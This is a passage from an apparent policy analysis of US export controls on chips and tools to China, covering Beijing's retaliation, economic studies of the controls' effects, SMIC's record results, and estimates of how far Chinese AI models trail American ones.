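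Critics can reasonably conclude that Beijing now has a say in American export controls, but the concessions were limited. Washington gave up a rule that had been in force for only weeks and its restriction on a chip weaker than Nvidia's best. It kept its main restrictions on advanced chips and tools, and ASML still couldn't sell China an EUV machine.

The United States and China continued to impose restrictions on each other despite the truce. In August 2026, China announced tighter export controls on drones and their main components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties for six American entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

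China answered the ownership rule in less than two weeks with controls on rare earths. Its response to the remote-access rule in November was milder at first. The foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", Xinhua reported, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither named a product or a date.

Beijing may have held back because the rule leaves room to negotiate while BIS takes comments and considers licences. A harsh response could also have helped supporters of stricter chip bills in Congress.

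### Whose dependence is quicker to replace?

The supplier countries can probably replace Chinese minerals and magnets sooner than China can replace EUV machines. Companies outside China already know how to refine gallium and rare earths and how to make magnets. Their main obstacles are cost, permits and the risk that cheap Chinese supplies will return and bankrupt them. Governments can reduce that risk by guaranteeing a price or building up reserves. China, by contrast, has not yet produced a working EUV machine, despite its government's spending.

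Replacing the minerals could still be slow. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce its reliance on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. Prices fell soon after the dispute, which weakened the incentive to do more, so a determined effort might be faster. Gallium should be easier to source elsewhere than the scarcer rare earths because the world uses only a few hundred tonnes a year and aluminium refineries can extract it as a by-product.

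China's dependence also varies by product. Its fabs can already buy many of their etching and deposition tools from Chinese suppliers, and CXMT may be able to produce HBM in quantity within a few years. China will take longer to make its own immersion lithography machines, and longest to make EUV machines. Some Chinese companies could therefore become less dependent on American chips before the United States has enough of its own magnets, while their fabs still need ASML's machines.

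Retaliation also does harm sooner than the controls do. A car factory can run out of magnets within weeks, while an AI company that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, and a fab that can't buy new tools can keep running the ones it has. The supplier countries may have the stronger position over ten years, but Beijing can cause more disruption in the first few months. In 2025, the United States made concessions before its controls had much effect. Larger reserves of magnets and minerals would help it hold out longer next time, and it could build up reserves much faster than it could open new mines.

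## What the controls have done to chip firms and to Chinese AI

Supporters of export controls hope to slow Chinese AI at a cost that American and allied firms can bear. Economists have measured that cost in several ways and have also studied the Chinese companies that lost their suppliers. They know much less about how the controls have affected Chinese AI, partly because Chinese AI companies say little about which chips they use.

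### What American firms lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studies American companies whose Chinese customers were added to a US export-control list. It compares each supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

In the 20 days after a customer's listing, the supplier's shares fell 2.5% relative to what standard models predicted. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. In the following years, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison firms, but capital spending didn't change significantly.

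The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these firms would pass the goods on or be listed next. Three years later, the suppliers had not made up for the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries. This counts against Khan and Flynn's premise that toolmakers would find other buyers. But the study covers every industry, and most of the listings it examines came before the chip controls of October 2022.

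CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked only at the chip industry and found no harm to research. It sorted the 30 companies in a leading stock index of chip firms in September 2024 by whether their executives had told investors that the controls affected them. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68% more on research and development than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After Huawei's listing in 2019, both groups had increased their spending by about 30%.

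CSIS doesn't conclude that controls are good for research. The October 2022 rules hit companies that sold AI chips, or the tools to make them, just before demand for both rose sharply. Their research might have grown faster with more Chinese sales. The choice of companies also makes the result look better, since a firm that had shrunk badly by 2024 would probably have left the index.

The two studies are consistent. A company can earn less from China than it would have without the controls and still spend more on research because its other customers are buying so much. This is roughly what happened to Nvidia.

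Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, written for ITIF, estimates what would happen if American chip companies could sell nothing at all to China. The research loss comes from a short calculation:

Lost research spending = Chinese demand for chips × American share × share of revenue spent on research

With figures for 2024, the lost sales are about $77 billion ($151.3 billion × 50.7%), and the lost research spending is 17.7% of that, or about $14 billion. This is about a quarter of what the American chip industry spent on research that year. In the report's mildest case, controls on particular Chinese companies cost American firms a tenth of their Chinese sales, and research spending falls by a little over $1 billion.

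In the model, American companies can't sell the chips to anyone else, and foreign rivals are free to take over the Chinese orders. Neither assumption fits AI chips in 2026, because Nvidia has a backlog of orders and the foreign direct product rule restricts its foreign rivals too. The estimate is a better guide to what would happen if trade in ordinary chips stopped completely while chipmakers had spare capacity.

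### What allied toolmakers gained

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports to China of products restricted by four rounds of American controls with exports of other products and exports to other countries.

American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking tools rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's tool exports more than doubled, and Japan's rose by 65%.

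These figures partly support the complaint of MATCH Act sponsors that allied firms sold China what American firms could not. The study found no significant fall in American tool exports, so the allied gains may not have come at American toolmakers' expense. Chinese fabs were probably stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules. The November 2023 controls brought a much larger increase (74%) than the October 2022 controls (28%), which fits this explanation.

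### What happened to the Chinese buyers

Findings differ on whether controls encourage research at Chinese companies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 American rule on goods that the Chinese military might use. Officials had planned to restrict 77 categories of goods but dropped 18, which let the economists compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

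Other researchers studied the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched companies on the list with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), by Kazunobu Hayakawa and Chih-hai Yang, used a similar method to study research spending. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa examined company accounts in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), a study for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

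| Study | Controls | Effect on the Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, firms added from 2013 to 2019 | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* | Entity List, data from 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending |
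| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, data from 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, no significant change in solvency |

The type of control may explain some of the disagreement. The 2007 rule cut companies off from particular goods, while an Entity List entry can also cut a company off from American partners. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

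The effect on the buyers' Chinese suppliers may matter more for self-reliance. After the 2007 rule, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled among Chinese firms that already supplied such goods. Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. A control can therefore hurt the company it targets while helping the Chinese firms that want to sell to it. In the chip industry, those firms include toolmakers like Naura.

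Patents are a weak measure of how good the replacements are, because firms also file them for commercial reasons. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad in fields under American restrictions, and suggested that they had less reason to invent for a shrinking American market.

The 58% fall in revenue is also only a rough guide to the effect of being listed. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, and the study required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so it leaves out companies that closed soon afterwards. Listed companies may also have moved business to new affiliates, in which case some of the missing revenue was not lost. Some firms differ greatly from the average. SMIC, for example, has record sales despite being on the Entity List.

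### What would have happened without controls

Judging the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese companies would have done without them. China was already trying to replace foreign chips in 2014, and its scientific base was growing well before that. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced the scientific papers behind Chinese patents. China produced 1% of that science in 2000 and 26% in 2025, and it passed the American share in 2021, a year before the broad chip controls. Anyone who simply compared China before and after October 2022 would attribute to the controls a trend that had started long before.

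Open trade can also create rivals. CSIS gives the example of Tesla, which makes cars in China without comparable American controls. It cites a 2024 press report that most of the company's early Chinese employees had gone to work for Chinese competitors. CSIS uses the example to argue that a few anecdotes can't show what would have happened under a different policy, and it doesn't claim that controls would have stopped China's electric-car industry.

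The 2007 rule offered an unusually good comparison because officials had dropped some goods at a late stage. The October 2022 rules allow no such comparison because they applied to China's whole advanced chip industry at once, leaving no similar group of Chinese firms unaffected. They also came just before the AI boom, which raised sales and research budgets on both sides.

### SMIC's record year

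SMIC should be one of the main winners if the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, and its results are consistent with that. Its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, and net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions have given the company a captive market for AI chips.

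SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and customers in China accounted for 90.8% of it, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Sales in China grew by 7% from the previous quarter, while sales elsewhere barely changed.

But Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the unexpected growth came from power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers for AI equipment. Foundries can make many such chips on older processes, and American rules generally let Chinese companies order those abroad. Protection explains why Huawei has its AI processors made at SMIC instead of TSMC, but it is a weaker explanation for other companies' orders of power chips from SMIC.

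A worldwide shortage of capacity is part of the explanation. Zhao expects it to be severe in 2027 and to last until at least the middle of 2028. In a shortage, a foundry can fill its fabs and raise its prices even without protection. Beijing also presses Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers. SMIC doesn't publish its revenue from 7 nm-class chips, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes.

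Xiang Ligang, the telecoms expert, told Ma that China would keep replacing foreign chips whether Washington tightened its controls or eased them. If he is right, this undercuts the argument that the controls backfire by sending Chinese customers to SMIC, because most of those customers would have moved anyway.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term but make its push for self-reliance more urgent and better organised. SMIC still has to turn its profits into better chips. It can spend them on more Chinese etching tools and more trial runs, but it can't buy an EUV machine.

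### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score. It reports that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The gap seems to have remained small in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI didn't directly compare China and the United States.

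Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further, saying the gap has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The United States also produced more leading models, 50 to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

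The two measures probably disagree because they test different things. The 2025 AI Index took its figures for the gap from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% comes from the same source, it is a lead of about 40 points on a rating of around 1,500, and the leading model would win about 56% of the votes. Two models can win nearly equal shares of such votes because both answer most people's questions well, even if one is much better at long or difficult work.

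Even the gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how one measures it. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models appear at irregular intervals and rarely have the same score. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 146 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind the American model it has beaten, but only five months behind the one it hasn't matched. Drawing a line between the two American scores to estimate when American models reached 146 gives a gap of a little over seven months. scaling01 prefers this kind of estimate.

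All of these figures cover only models that companies have released. Both countries have also released stronger ones since the spring.

### Why a large shortage of chips can mean a small lag

Huawei's 2026 chips will have about a twenty-sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's, so a lag of seven months may seem surprisingly short. But the amount of computing power behind the best models grows so fast that even a large disadvantage amounts to a fairly short delay. A simple model shows why:

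Lag in years = log(leader's advantage in computing power) / log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

"Effective" computing power includes gains from better methods as well as from more chips. Suppose that each year the leading labs use five times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Effective computing power then grows fifteenfold a year. A lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 10 months behind, and one with a twenty-sixth would be about 14 months behind.

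Chinese companies also have far more chips than Huawei makes. ChinaTalk estimates that they have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including rented and smuggled chips. That is about an eighth of the world total that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. If American companies had three-quarters of that total, they had about six times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Under the formula, this corresponds to a lag of about eight months.

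That is close to what Epoch AI measured, though the growth rates are only assumptions, and individual labs train models, not whole countries. The calculation shows that chips can matter even when the gap between models is narrow. It also suggests that if stricter enforcement left Chinese labs without foreign chips, and the American advantage grew from six times to 26, the lag would grow by about six months.

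### Research, training and customers

An AI company divides its computing power among running experiments, training its main models, and answering customers' requests. Suppose customers' requests take 60 units. A company with 100 units has 40 left for experiments and training. A rival with six times as much computing power and the same customer demand has 540 left, more than 13 times as much.

Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put a massive amount of computing power into research on the next generation, while his own team was stretched thin because serving customers took most of its computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at less than 20%.

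The shortage hurts training as well. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computing power. Because DeepSeek was admitting a weakness in its own product, this is better evidence than a general complaint about sanctions. Together with the earlier remarks by DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and a Tencent executive, it leaves little doubt that the shortage is real.

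Chinese chips have so far helped more with running models for customers (inference) than with training them. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model became famous in January 2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but ran into repeated technical problems, even with Huawei engineers there to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the new model came out late.

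A new kind of chip is harder to use for training a model than for running a finished one, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. A company running a finished model can spread the work over many small groups of chips and restart any group that fails. Counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how much they help with training. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips in April 2026, which shows that Huawei's software has improved, but not that Ascend is as good as Nvidia's chips for training.

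### Other reasons the gap is narrow

Chinese labs have learned to get more out of their chips. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand of Nvidia's H800s and reorganised the work to cope with the slow links between them, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save computing power.

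The H800 matched the H100 except for its slower links, so DeepSeek's success with it shows that the original limit on link speed was a poor control. That success is weak evidence of what a lab could do with only Chinese chips. American labs can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on many more chips, so a published efficiency gain will narrow the gap only temporarily.

Chinese labs also benefit from American openness. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers made extensive use of American open models. They could also use vLLM, a free program for running language models that lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests. In the same study, Chinese developers copied far more open-source language-model projects than usual around major American policy announcements, while American developers copied only slightly more. The announcements may not have caused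 the increase, because China was already promoting open-source software before the controls.

Rented and smuggled chips are a different kind of explanation, because they suggest that the controls have had too many gaps to test how much Chinese models depend on advanced chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may provide a better test. If it stops most large rentals and Chinese models then fall further behind, foreign chips had probably kept the gap from widening. But the effect could take a year or more to show, because labs will still benefit from the models they have already trained on those chips.

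Another explanation is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which can number in the millions. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese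 models had caught up so far, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The second view is more plausible, because DeepSeek's published methods and the large stock of foreign chips clearly helped as well. Distillation works best when there is a stronger model to copy, so a company can more easily use it to catch up than to take the lead. It also doesn't provide the chips a company needs to serve its customers. If distillation does explain much of the narrow gap, the chip controls have held back Chinese research more than one would infer from the models' scores.

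### If AI speeds up AI research

The value of a lead of several months depends on how long it lasts and what the leader can do with it. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a durable lead, and notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri is arguing against the claim that the United States should drop safety rules to stay ahead, but the same reasoning would count against accepting serious drawbacks from export controls if they gained only a few months.

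Miller gives the controls more credit in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. He thinks they have given the United States a commanding lead in key parts of the competition, but he is unsure whether that lead will last.

A lead could become harder to close if AI does more of the work of building AI. scaling01 counts the speedup that developers get from new AI among the factors that determine the gap. A lab with a better model would have a better research assistant, and with more chips it could run more copies. In that case, controls that limit China's computing power over the next few years would matter more, and Huawei's market position in the 2030s would matter less. But Chinese labs would also get faster as their own models improved, and they could still learn from what American labs publish or release.

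The gap in months could also become misleading. In the simple model above, a lab with a sixth of the leader's computing power is about eight months behind. If AI doubled the pace of progress in both countries, the same lab would be only four months behind. China would appear to be catching up, even though the difference between the two countries' models was as large as before.
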